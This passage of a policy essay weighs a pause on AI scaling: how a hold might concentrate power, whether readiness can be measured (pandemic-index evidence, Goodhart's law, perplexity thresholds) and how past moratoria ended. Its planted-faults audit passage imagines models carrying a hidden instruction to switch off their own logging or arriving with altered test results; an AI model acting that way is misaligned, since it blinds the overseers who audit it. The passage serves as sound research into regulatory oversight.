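Defenders of a hold can reply that scaling without one also concentrates power, perhaps faster. 80,000 Hours points out that once AI does all the work of AI research, a company that pauses for a month could fall several months behind. A rival that automates its research later could fall behind in the same way, even without pausing. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and its systems do three months' worth of research every month, while the rival does one. After six months the leader has done 18 months of research and the rival six, so the lead has grown to 14 months. If both companies instead keep to a ceiling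 at the leader's current level, the rival catches up in two months.

This answers the objection that a hold freezes the leader's technical advantage, as long as the ceiling applies to internal models as well as released ones. It doesn't answer the objection about money, because the leader may still have more customers and chips when the hold ends. But current models remain available, so rivals can compete on price and on what they build around those models. Regulators can also use ordinary competition law against a company that tries to shut others out.

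How much to fear a tyrannical authority depends on what it has to watch. Drago and Laine cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "High-tech Panopticon," in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings. Bostrom was considering a world in which ordinary individuals could cause mass destruction. An authority enforcing a hold on AI scaling can mostly watch a few companies and their data centers, at least while frontier training needs so many chips. Enforcement will have to become more intrusive as that need shrinks, so a long hold threatens liberty more than a short one.

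The reply works better for a hold that several institutions run than for a joint project. A hold can separate the people who set the ceiling from the people who build models, just as financial regulators don't usually run banks. Courts can review the authority's decisions, and its powers can expire unless legislatures renew them. A joint project would put most of the advanced work inside one organization, and outside rivals could no longer expose its mistakes or compete with it.

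Given this objection, some of the political conditions should apply earlier. If rules on command and independent audits are required only at the end, whoever runs the hold could operate for years without them. An authority that can stop every frontier developer should have to follow such rules from the first day, and a joint project should have to pass a command drill before it trains any models. Shared gains and a public vote on stronger models can come later, since neither would prevent misuse of the hold in its first month.

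## Whether readiness can be measured

Suppose a government will allow AI scaling to resume only once every essential worker has a fitted respirator. Officials would need to define clearly who counts as essential and what counts as fitted. Outsiders would need a way to check that the condition had been met, perhaps by visiting a sample of hospitals and power stations without warning. Officials would also need to predict whether those hospitals and power stations would keep running in a pandemic if every worker had a respirator.

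Making a readiness condition easier to check often moves it further from what people care about. "Every hospital has a pandemic plan" is well defined and easy to observe, but the plans may be useless. "Society can withstand the next generation of models" would predict a good result almost by definition, but nobody could observe whether it had been met.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

An input measure counts resources, such as the money a government spends on respirators. An output measure counts work done, such as the number of respirators delivered. An outcome measure records whether the work achieves its purpose in a test, such as the share of workers who can put on a respirator that seals properly within a day of an alarm.

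Inputs such as spending and staffing are the easiest to observe, because budgets and payrolls already record them, but they usually predict the least. Outcome measures take more work, because someone has to design and run a test, and the test is only a substitute for the real event. No one can fully observe whether a hospital would survive an attack by a stronger model until that model exists, which is too late if the hospital's readiness was a condition for building the model.

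The Institute for Progress' targets for DNA screening include an output, that 80% of suppliers screen their orders, and an outcome, that 90% recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If a government adopted only the 80% target, suppliers could meet it with software that misses most dangerous sequences.

### The Global Health Security Index

The best evidence on whether a readiness score predicts anything comes from public health. In late 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries developed the framework, which combined 85 sub-indicators in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with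 international norms, and the risk environment, which covered conditions such as political stability and infrastructure. The average score was about 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

COVID-19 tested these scores within months. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 rich countries by cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of May 15, 2020, and gave the four rankings equal weight. Countries with higher index scores tended to do worse (rank correlation of −0.41). The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th, while New Zealand, whose index score was only 54, came first.

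This test was crude. One of its four measures, the recovery rate, was 124% for New Zealand, which is impossible, and under 1% for the United Kingdom. The test was also done very early in the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with deaths per person in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

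*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, another early comparison, set the GHS Index beside the World Health Organization's own assessment of countries. The two sets of scores were closely correlated (0.82), but higher scores on either were associated with somewhat more deaths (correlations of 0.31 and 0.37), so agreement between expert assessments doesn't show that they measure the right thing.

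Later researchers tried to make the comparison fairer. Countries with good health systems count more of their dead and tend to have older populations, whom COVID-19 was much more likely to kill. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that, with income held constant, each 10% increase in the GHS score was associated with 3% more reported deaths after 300 days. After correction for undercounting, the same increase was associated with 7% fewer deaths. Adjusting for age as well made it 10% fewer, a result at the edge of statistical significance.

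The largest favorable study is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people in each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

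ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ(*uᵢ* × *pᵢ*)

Here *uᵢ* is the American death rate in age group *i*, and *pᵢ* is the number of people of that age in the country. A country with 12,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 10,000, has a ratio of 1.2. The correlation between GHS scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths once age was taken into account.

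A correlation of −0.39 means the scores account for about 15% of the variation between countries (0.39²). Ledesma and colleagues found this correlation using excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but not using those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Their main analysis also used the index's 2021 edition, with the 2019 edition as a check, whereas an exit condition would have to predict events that come after the measurement.

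Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, another careful study, which covered 177 countries up to September 2021. They also corrected for undercounting and age, but they analysed infection rates and death rates among the infected separately, and adjusted for income, body weight, smoking and several other factors. None of the preparedness indices had a meaningful association with either rate, but higher trust was associated with fewer infections. If that association was causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented about 40% of infections.

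Bollyky and colleagues may have adjusted away a real benefit of preparedness, or Ledesma and colleagues may have left in a spurious one. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, published in July 2026, supports the second explanation. In it, Jang, Choi and colleagues followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across the full sample, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers separated advanced from emerging economies, the association weakened and was not significant within either group in most years. Splitting the sample makes a real effect harder to detect, but the result suggests that the score was largely a proxy for national wealth and working institutions.

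The details in Ledesma and colleagues' study fit that reading. The mortality ratio had a correlation of −0.60 with the indicator for government effectiveness, −0.12 with the one for exercising response plans, and −0.11 with the one for the epidemiology workforce. A briefing by PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, reports that the index predicted lower excess mortality outside islands but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands, where governments may have found it easier to keep the virus out.

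A failed prediction in 2020 therefore doesn't show that preparation is useless. Nor does a successful one in 2023 show that a government can save lives by raising its score, because these studies compare different countries. An exit condition would push one country to change, and comparing Denmark with Bulgaria can't establish what would happen if Bulgaria hired more epidemiologists. Researchers also needed a pandemic, and then several years of work on the data, to learn this much. Calibrating the conditions for a capability hold in the same way would require an AI catastrophe.

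### What AI readiness indices measure

National AI readiness indices mostly measure readiness to benefit from AI, rather than readiness to resume scaling it. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments by how ready they are to use AI in public services. Its 2024 Government AI Readiness Index covered government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, workers' skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics. A country could do well on both without employing anyone who can find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, and a government that adopts AI quickly may have more to protect.

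The closest existing scores for dangerous systems concern companies. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 developers' safety frameworks and calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. They graded what companies had written down, and they warn that this may not match what companies do. Nobody has shown that a developer scoring 54% would have fewer accidents than one scoring 18%, so a legislature that made 54% an exit condition would repeat the mistake of trusting the GHS Index before anyone had tested it.

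One of their criteria would be useful for societal conditions, though. They want developers to pair each indicator of risk with an indicator of control, so that a given level of danger requires a given level of protection. A government could do the same. For example, if models can break into a simulated company network without human help, operators of essential services might have to show that they can detect and remove an intruder within a day.

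### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. The broader modern version of Goodhart's law is that a measure used as a target stops measuring what it used to.

Pandemic plans are a good example. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, countries with better national emergency plans tended to have lower mortality ratios (a correlation of −0.23), probably in part because competent governments write plans. If a treaty required every country to publish a plan before scaling resumed, every country would soon have one, some of them copied from a neighbor. Even if every country reported truthfully, having a plan would then be almost no evidence of competence.

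During a pause in scaling, developers would have a strong incentive to influence any measure of readiness. A developer with billions of dollars at stake could lend engineers to the regulator, help write the audit manual and pay for research arguing that the pass mark was too strict. Some of this might improve oversight, which makes it hard to forbid.

People who want the hold to continue could push readiness scores down, for example by understaffing the regulator so that it fails its test. If everyone with influence wanted a higher score, readers could discount it, but when rich companies push it up and hostile politicians push it down, nobody knows which way to correct it.

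Outcome measures usually resist this pressure better than input or output measures, because getting better at the job is often the easiest way to pass a well-designed test. It also helps to decide who will run the test and what counts as a pass before the hold begins. The test's designers should keep its contents secret and change them each time. These precautions are of little use if the government that wants a particular result can replace the testers.

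### Twenty planted faults

"The regulator can oversee stronger systems" is too vague to be an exit condition. A drafter could turn it into any of the three kinds of measure.

| Kind of measure | Example | An easy way to meet it without better oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The regulator employs 200 technical staff | Hire people with the right job titles and little experience |
| Output | It completes 40 audits a year | Make the audits short |
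| Outcome | It finds at least 90% of planted faults in a blind exercise | Plant obvious faults, or leak the answers |

The blind exercise works like the test for hidden loyalties but covers a wider range of faults. The regulator examines 40 systems, 20 of which each contain one serious fault planted by an independent team. One model might have a hidden instruction to switch off its own logging, and another might come with altered test results. The regulator's auditors don't know how many systems have faults. The clean systems are included because a regulator that declared every system dangerous would otherwise get a perfect score.

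Suppose the auditors appear to pass by finding 18 of the 20 faults, or 90%. These faults are only a sample of those they might meet, so the auditors may have been lucky. The 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 70% to 97% (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). The exercise is good evidence that they find more than two thirds of such faults, but it doesn't establish that they find 90%.

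Finding all 20 faults in an exercise wouldn't show that auditors find at least 90% of faults. When they find all *n* faults, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which is about 84% for 20 faults. They would have to find 35 out of 35 to raise it to 90%. If they missed one in every 20, the exercise would need about 140 faults to reach the same lower bound. If their true detection rate were exactly 90%, no exercise of any size could reliably show that it was higher.

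The law could set a pass mark of 18 out of 20 and accept that some results will be wrong. A regulator that finds 80% of faults on average would then pass about 21% of the time, and one that finds 90% would fail about 32% of the time. If the weaker regulator could take the exercise three times, with new faults each time, its chance of passing at least once would rise to about 50%. Developers who wanted the hold to end would presumably ask for retakes.

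A larger exercise reduces the role of luck, but planting 140 realistic faults would be slow and expensive. The faults would also have to differ from one another, since an auditor who can spot one altered test report can probably spot 20. More seriously, people can plant only the faults they can think of, in the models they already have. The interval of 70% to 97% covers luck in the choice of faults, but not the possibility that the next generation of models will fail in a way nobody planted.

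### Panels, forecasts, drills and safety cases

A drill like this is the best way to measure readiness for a task that people can rehearse, but it can be a poor measure if officials count only whether it took place. The weak correlation for exercising response plans in Ledesma and colleagues' data is a reason for caution about such counts, not evidence that realistic drills don't work.

Many questions about readiness, such as whether courts would stand up to a popular president, are hard to answer with a drill. A panel of experts can consider evidence that no single number captures. But its members may share blind spots, as the close agreement between the two preparedness indices suggests, and whoever appoints them can influence the verdict. If the panel published its reasons and dissents, its mistakes would at least be easier to find afterwards.

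Forecasters could instead estimate the probability of a catastrophe if scaling resumed. This would predict the risk directly, whereas the other methods do so only indirectly. But the forecasters' accuracy would be hard to check. Suppose they put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the true figure is 2%. There would still be about an 82% chance of ten years passing without one, and the forecasters would look right. If the hold continued because of their estimate, nobody would learn what resuming would have led to.

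Forecasts about smaller events are much easier to score. Forecasters could estimate how many water utilities will install an urgent patch within a week, or how many planted faults the regulator will find next spring. Those who proved accurate would deserve more weight on the larger question, though skill at predicting patching may not carry over to predicting disasters.

The remaining option is a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For an AI model, it might rest on the claim that the model can't do something dangerous, that controls would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. A government could make a similar argument about society, for example that hospitals would survive the attacks that the next models make possible, because attackers will get those models at least six months after defenders,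 hospitals install urgent patches within a week, and staff can work without computers for three days. Each part would need its own evidence, and a hostile reviewer could challenge the weakest part.

A safety case, unlike an index, doesn't average away a fatal gap. On an index, a country with superb laboratories might score high even though its hospitals couldn't operate for an hour without the internet. But a safety case can be long and impressive and still be wrong, and it can't determine how much risk is acceptable. It works best for deciding which drills to run, with a panel judging whether the results together are good enough.

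### Which conditions can be measured

No condition does equally well on definition, observation and prediction, but the four conditions differ a good deal.

| Condition | How measurable | What a test could show | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and biological defenses | Well, for named systems and suppliers | Whether operators install patches on time and suppliers refuse dangerous DNA orders | Whether the defenses would work against attacks using the next models |
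| Government capacity | Partly | Whether auditors find faults and officials reach a decision in time | Whether political leaders would act on the result |
| International agreement | Partly | Whether a text is in force and inspectors catch planted violations | Whether a state would keep to it after gaining a lead |
| Distributed power | Hardly at all | Whether a forbidden command fails in a drill | Whether courts, legislatures and voters could still remove whoever controls the models |

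Defenses rate highest for verifiability because the tasks are concrete and repeatable. Patching speed, for example, has a clear unit and deadline. This rating applies to particular defenses, not to a country's whole resilience. Finke graded a general preparedness condition only medium for verifiability, and even that is higher than the history of the GHS Index warrants.

Government capacity and international agreement each depend on both skill and political choices. A drill can test the skill of auditors or inspectors, but not whether a president will listen to them when a rival is catching up. Distributed power depends almost entirely on such choices. Polls can measure opinion, but their results depend too heavily on the wording of the question to be a good measure of consent.

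The pandemic studies are a reason to be cautious about dropping the conditions that are hard to measure. Plans, laboratories and trained staff were among the things governments could most easily count and improve, but they correlated modestly with survival at best. Government effectiveness and trust had stronger correlations, and those are much harder to raise by order or to test with a drill. If AI is similar, a country could pass every test in the table and still cope badly because its leaders ignored the auditors or its people ignored the warnings.

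The parallel is inexact because a hospital that has patched a software flaw is protected against it even if few people trust the government, whereas slowing a virus depends on millions of people changing their behavior. The more a defense depends on public cooperation, the less a drill with trained staff can reveal about it. Measurable conditions are therefore safest where the protection is mostly technical, and legislators who adopt them should state plainly which dangers the conditions don't cover.

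### Technical readiness is hard to measure too

Making a hold depend on technical conditions alone would not avoid these problems, because technical conditions have similar ones. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that OpenAI would use to help set capability thresholds, has several of them.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026, gives the company's own perplexity figures. On OpenAI's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model.

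Pachocki admits that the numbers are hard to compare across laboratories, because developers train and test on different data. OpenAI's figures are based on its own internal code, so outsiders can't simply repeat the measurement. Models also divide text into tokens differently. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a comparison of 19 models on Wikipedia text, found that this alone could change perplexity by up to 21.6%. By comparison, the whole drop from GPT-3.5 to the mathematical model is about 20%. The two percentages come from different models and text, and the benchmark offers a way to correct for the difference in tokens, but an uncorrected comparison between two companies could be worthless.

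It is also hard to predict abilities from perplexity. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Mowshowitz points out that the measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from training after pretraining and from models that reason in writing before they answer, and perplexity doesn't capture either.

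Goodhart's law would apply here too. A developer bound by a limit on perplexity could leave pretraining unchanged and put its computing power into reinforcement learning, so its models would keep improving while the official measure stayed the same. Pachocki would use perplexity alongside other measurements, which should help, but he set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS' *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI has since conceded that interpreting any shared standard will take some judgment. The planted-faults exercise also requires judgment, but someone outside the regulator knows how many faults the regulator should have found.

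## Past moratoria that waited for rules, institutions or consent

Fields other than AI have had moratoria tied to a condition rather than a date. Scientists, governments and treaty bodies have halted recombinant DNA experiments, research that makes viruses more dangerous, commercial whaling, the building of nuclear plants in California and the editing of human embryos, each time giving some account of what would have to change before the work could resume. The first two moratoria ended within four years, the next two have lasted for decades, and the one on embryo editing had a condition that nobody could test.

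### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. They usually grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can pass genes to bacteria that cause disease. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. No accident had prompted the request, and the 11 signatories acknowledged that they were judging potential risks with little experimental evidence.

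The signatories asked for restraint until the hazards had been "better evaluated or until adequate methods are developed" to stop the molecules spreading. This was much easier to satisfy than a demand for both, because good containment would be enough even if nobody learned how dangerous the molecules were. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the research, to set up an advisory committee to work on the problem, and they wanted an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

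The meeting took place seven months later at Asilomar, in California. Participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). They matched four levels of containment to four levels of estimated risk. The lowest level required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. Some experiments stayed off limits, including any with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

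NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which took effect on June 23, 1976, just under 23 months after the letter. According to NIH (1976), they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and still prohibited some experiments.

The moratorium ended quickly largely because the people who controlled the condition for ending it wanted to resume. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency paying for most of the research had a conflict of interest in regulating it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fear that restraint would collapse also affected the timing. NIH's director, Fredrickson, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists" and that some towns were threatening to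 regulate or prohibit the work themselves. He therefore issued the guidelines before NIH had finished assessing their environmental impact, and the final assessment came out 16 months later, in October 1977.

The guidelines needed revision within six months. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not brought in more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become an epidemic pathogen. The guidelines had no procedure for amending them, so they barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced. A revised version in January 1979 relaxed containment for many experiments and allowed for the rules to be abolished eventually.

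Congress considered 12 bills to regulate the research and passed none. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the first guidelines were binding only on work that NIH supported, although other federal agencies soon adopted them. The guidelines have far outlasted the moratorium, and in August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the current version with a broader biosafety policy.

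### The pause on gain-of-function funding

In this dispute, gain-of-function research means work that makes a pathogen more dangerous or transmissible, often to learn how it might evolve. The US government stopped new funding for some of this work on October 17, 2014, after a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories, described in NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. An agency head could allow an exception if public health or national security urgently required it.

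The U.S. Government (2014) said the pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" led it to adopt a new policy on such research. It allowed six months for an advisory board and a scientific conference, then three months to write the policy. The process was supposed to take less than a year but took 38 months.

NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, the day its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), issued a framework for reviewing proposals to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) notes that the recommended policy for such reviews had been ready since January 9. The pause therefore continued for more than 11 months after the government had decided roughly how the reviews should work.

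Some experts thought the framework left important questions open, such as how researchers should publish dangerous findings, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. HHS listed only three projects that went through the framework, two of which had passed scientific review in 2013 and were then held up by the pause. In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Public Health Preparedness* that the framework didn't make clear how HHS reviewed and approved proposals, and that other gaps might let risky research escape review.

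The government wrote a replacement policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also provided for a new suspension of funding "at least until the completion of the policy." The same order set the missed deadline for DNA screening.

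The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order, and officials released it eight days later, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for research it defines as dangerous gain-of-function and sets no date or condition for lifting the ban. An independent body will review borderline proposals.

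The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) continues the suspension of borderline research until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the review mechanisms exist. A scientist who read the 2025 order might reasonably have expected to resume work in September 2025.

### Commercial whaling since 1982

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. It had come to regard its own rules for managing whale stocks as deficient. The *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* committed the Commission to keep the decision under review, using the best scientific advice, and to assess its effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest." That deadline applied only to the review, so the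 zero limits would not expire when it passed.

As the amendment required, scientists reassessed major stocks. They also designed a procedure for calculating how many whales hunters could safely kill, given the uncertainty in population counts. The Commission accepted the specification in 1992 (International Whaling Commission, 1994). In 1993 it declined to put the procedure into effect, and the chairman of its Scientific Committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission endorsed the full procedure in 1994, so the scientific part of the condition was essentially complete 12 years after the vote.

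Members of the International Whaling Commission also wanted a scheme of inspectors and observers to make sure whalers kept to their catch limits. In 1994 the commission announced that it would not consider limits above zero until the scheme was complete. The demand was reasonable, since whaling countries had a history of misreporting catches, but it also gave governments that opposed all whaling a second chance to prevent it.

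In July 1992 a spokesman expected the International Whaling Commission to develop the inspection scheme that year and thought whaling might resume in 1994 (Los Angeles Times, 1992). A British government answer in Hansard (1995) reported little progress. Catch limits were still zero in the Commission's annual report (International Whaling Commission, 1998). In 2006 members acknowledged that the negotiations were at an impasse, and they never agreed on the scheme.

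Governments disagreed over who should pay for observers, how to trace whale meat and whether completing the scheme should automatically lift the moratorium. These disputes reflected a change in what many of them wanted. Some had voted for a pause while scientists worked out the rules, but by the 1990s a large group thought nobody should hunt whales for profit. In 2018 a majority adopted a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. These governments saw a moratorium that never ended as a success. Many whale populations have grown since hunting declined.

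The countries most eager to hunt whales found ways around the moratorium. A government that objected to the amendment in time was not bound by it, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the same year. A capability hold would have little point if it let a leading AI developer's government opt out like this.

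### New nuclear plants in California

In 1976 California's Legislature barred new nuclear power plants until the state's energy commission finds that there is a demonstrated and federally approved way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste (Public Resources Code section 25524.2). The commission must report its finding to the Legislature, and either house then has 100 legislative days to reject it. Plants already under construction were exempt.

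The moratorium was a response to the growing stock of spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years and which power companies were keeping at their reactors. Voters were also about to decide on Proposition 15, a ballot measure against nuclear power that they rejected in June 1976. The law offered a milder alternative, and its condition for lifting the moratorium sounded achievable. But in January 1978 the commission found that no approved means of disposal existed.

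The US Supreme Court upheld California's law in 1983, in a case brought by the utility Pacific Gas & Electric. Only the federal government may regulate the radiological safety of nuclear plants, but the Court accepted that California's reason was economic. A plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down early or face unpredictable costs.

At the time, the federal government seemed likely to meet the condition. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required it to start collecting spent fuel by January 31, 1998. In 1987 Congress decided to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the state's politicians fought the plan for decades. The Obama administration moved to abandon it in 2010, and funding stopped soon afterwards. In 2025 the United States had no permanent repository for high-level commercial waste open or under construction, and California's law was still in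 force.

California can't meet the condition for lifting its moratorium on new nuclear plants by itself, because it can't build a national waste repository. The federal officials who could build one answered to voters elsewhere, and Nevadans had little reason to accept nuclear waste so that California could have new reactors. The California Legislature could still repeal the law at any time. In 2022 it voted to keep the Diablo Canyon plant, which the law had exempted, open for up to five more years, but it left the ban on new plants in place. The moratorium has therefore lasted for political as well as technical reasons.

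### Human germline editing and "broad societal consensus"

Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so a person born from them can pass the change to their children. It became a practical possibility after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In April 2015 Chinese researchers reported using CRISPR on human embryos that couldn't have developed into babies. That December, scientists met in Washington for an international summit. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, led its organizing committee.

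The organizers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. They didn't specify which society they meant, how large a majority would count as broad, or who would declare that a consensus existed. Germany and China might reach different conclusions, as might patients and bishops within one country. The summit had no authority to enforce its statement.

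Later reports mostly replaced the phrase with a condition that was easier to meet. The US National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) would permit trials under strict criteria, including continuing public participation. This replaced a requirement for consent with a requirement to consult, which a government can meet whether or not anyone reaches agreement.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, partly because doctors already had safer ways of preventing HIV infection. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

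The births showed that an international statement couldn't stop someone prepared to ignore it. A clearer condition might not have stopped He Jiankui either, since he had also failed any ordinary test of safety or medical need. But the vague wording left responsible researchers unable to tell whether they were getting closer to permission, and it gave governments no procedure to follow.

The organizers of the second summit, which opened in Hong Kong days after the announcement, called the births deeply disturbing but said it was time to define a responsible path toward clinical trials. Their criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and long-term follow-up, but no longer included societal consensus.

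Some scientists wanted to keep societal consensus as a condition. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019), Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and colleagues proposed banning all clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Afterwards a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in international discussion, evaluated the case openly and determined that its own society broadly agreed. Paul Berg, the first signatory of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, was a co-author. This made clear whose consensus counted and who would judge it, though a government would still have to decide how much agreement was enough.

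In *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), an international commission asked for extensive societal dialogue before a country decided whether to permit the practice. At the third international summit on human genome editing, in 2023, the organizers required legal authorization, rigorous oversight and reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, and concluded that these conditions had not been met. Legal authorization is a much better condition for ending a moratorium than consensus, because anyone can check whether a legislature has passed a law. It is also less demanding, since a legislature can pass a law that half the country opposes.

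### Who could end each moratorium

The table sets out who controlled each exit, and what happened if nobody acted.

| Moratorium | Who controlled the exit | What had to change | Could opponents block it? | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The researchers, then NIH | Better evaluation or adequate containment | Not easily, although towns and courts could have | Voluntary restraint weakened |
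| Gain-of-function, 2014 | The US executive branch | Adoption of a policy | Mainly by delaying the policy | Funding stayed paused |
| Whaling, 1982 | Members of the Whaling Commission | A catch procedure, then an inspection scheme and new limits | Yes, with just over a quarter of the votes | Limits stayed at zero |
| California nuclear plants, 1976 | Federal officials, the state commission and the Legislature | An approved, demonstrated means of waste disposal | Yes, by stopping a repository | The ban stayed in force |
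| Germline editing, 2015 | Nobody in particular | Safety and broad societal consensus | Yes, by continuing to disagree | National laws decided |

For each of the short moratoria, a single institution could meet the condition for ending it, and that institution wanted the research to continue in some form. This explains their length better than whether the condition was a document or a state of the world. An inspection scheme for whaling is also a document, and a competent committee could have drafted one in a few months. It never took effect because countries that disliked the consequences had to agree to it. California's condition was a fact about waste disposal, but it also went unmet mostly because people who could block it had reason to.

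None of the five moratoria had a deadline with a default outcome if the exit condition was still unmet. The promised review of whaling by 1990 came closest. The default outcome can decide the result when both sides have enough votes to block a change. Setting new whaling catch limits takes three quarters of the votes cast. In 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27, so only 40% supported it. If the zero limits had been due to lapse that year unless renewed by the same three-quarters majority, the same votes would have ended the moratorium, because the 41 opponents made up only 60%.

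This is only an illustration, since governments would have lobbied differently and recruited different allies under another rule. But it suggests that drafters of an AI agreement should argue about what happens if nobody acts as hard as they argue about the condition for resuming. Legal moratoria tended to persist when nobody acted, while the voluntary one on recombinant DNA was already breaking down when NIH intervened. A voluntary capability hold among AI companies would probably be more like the recombinant DNA moratorium.

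Five hand-picked cases can't show how often such moratoria end or how long they usually last. These cases are well known partly because they worked neatly or dragged on, and a different selection could surely change the balance. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of an exit condition. For instance, countries disagreed about whether killing whales was ethical, which no inspection scheme could settle. Finke's nine arms-control and environmental treaties add little because they had no readiness conditions.

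The comparison with AI is weakest on speed. NIH's rules were out of date within six months, and frontier AI now moves faster than recombinant DNA research did in the 1970s. A hold would also slow only the developers who joined it. The recombinant DNA scientists did not expect that a competitor who ignored their moratorium for a few months might gain a permanent advantage. If they had, they probably would not have observed it so well.

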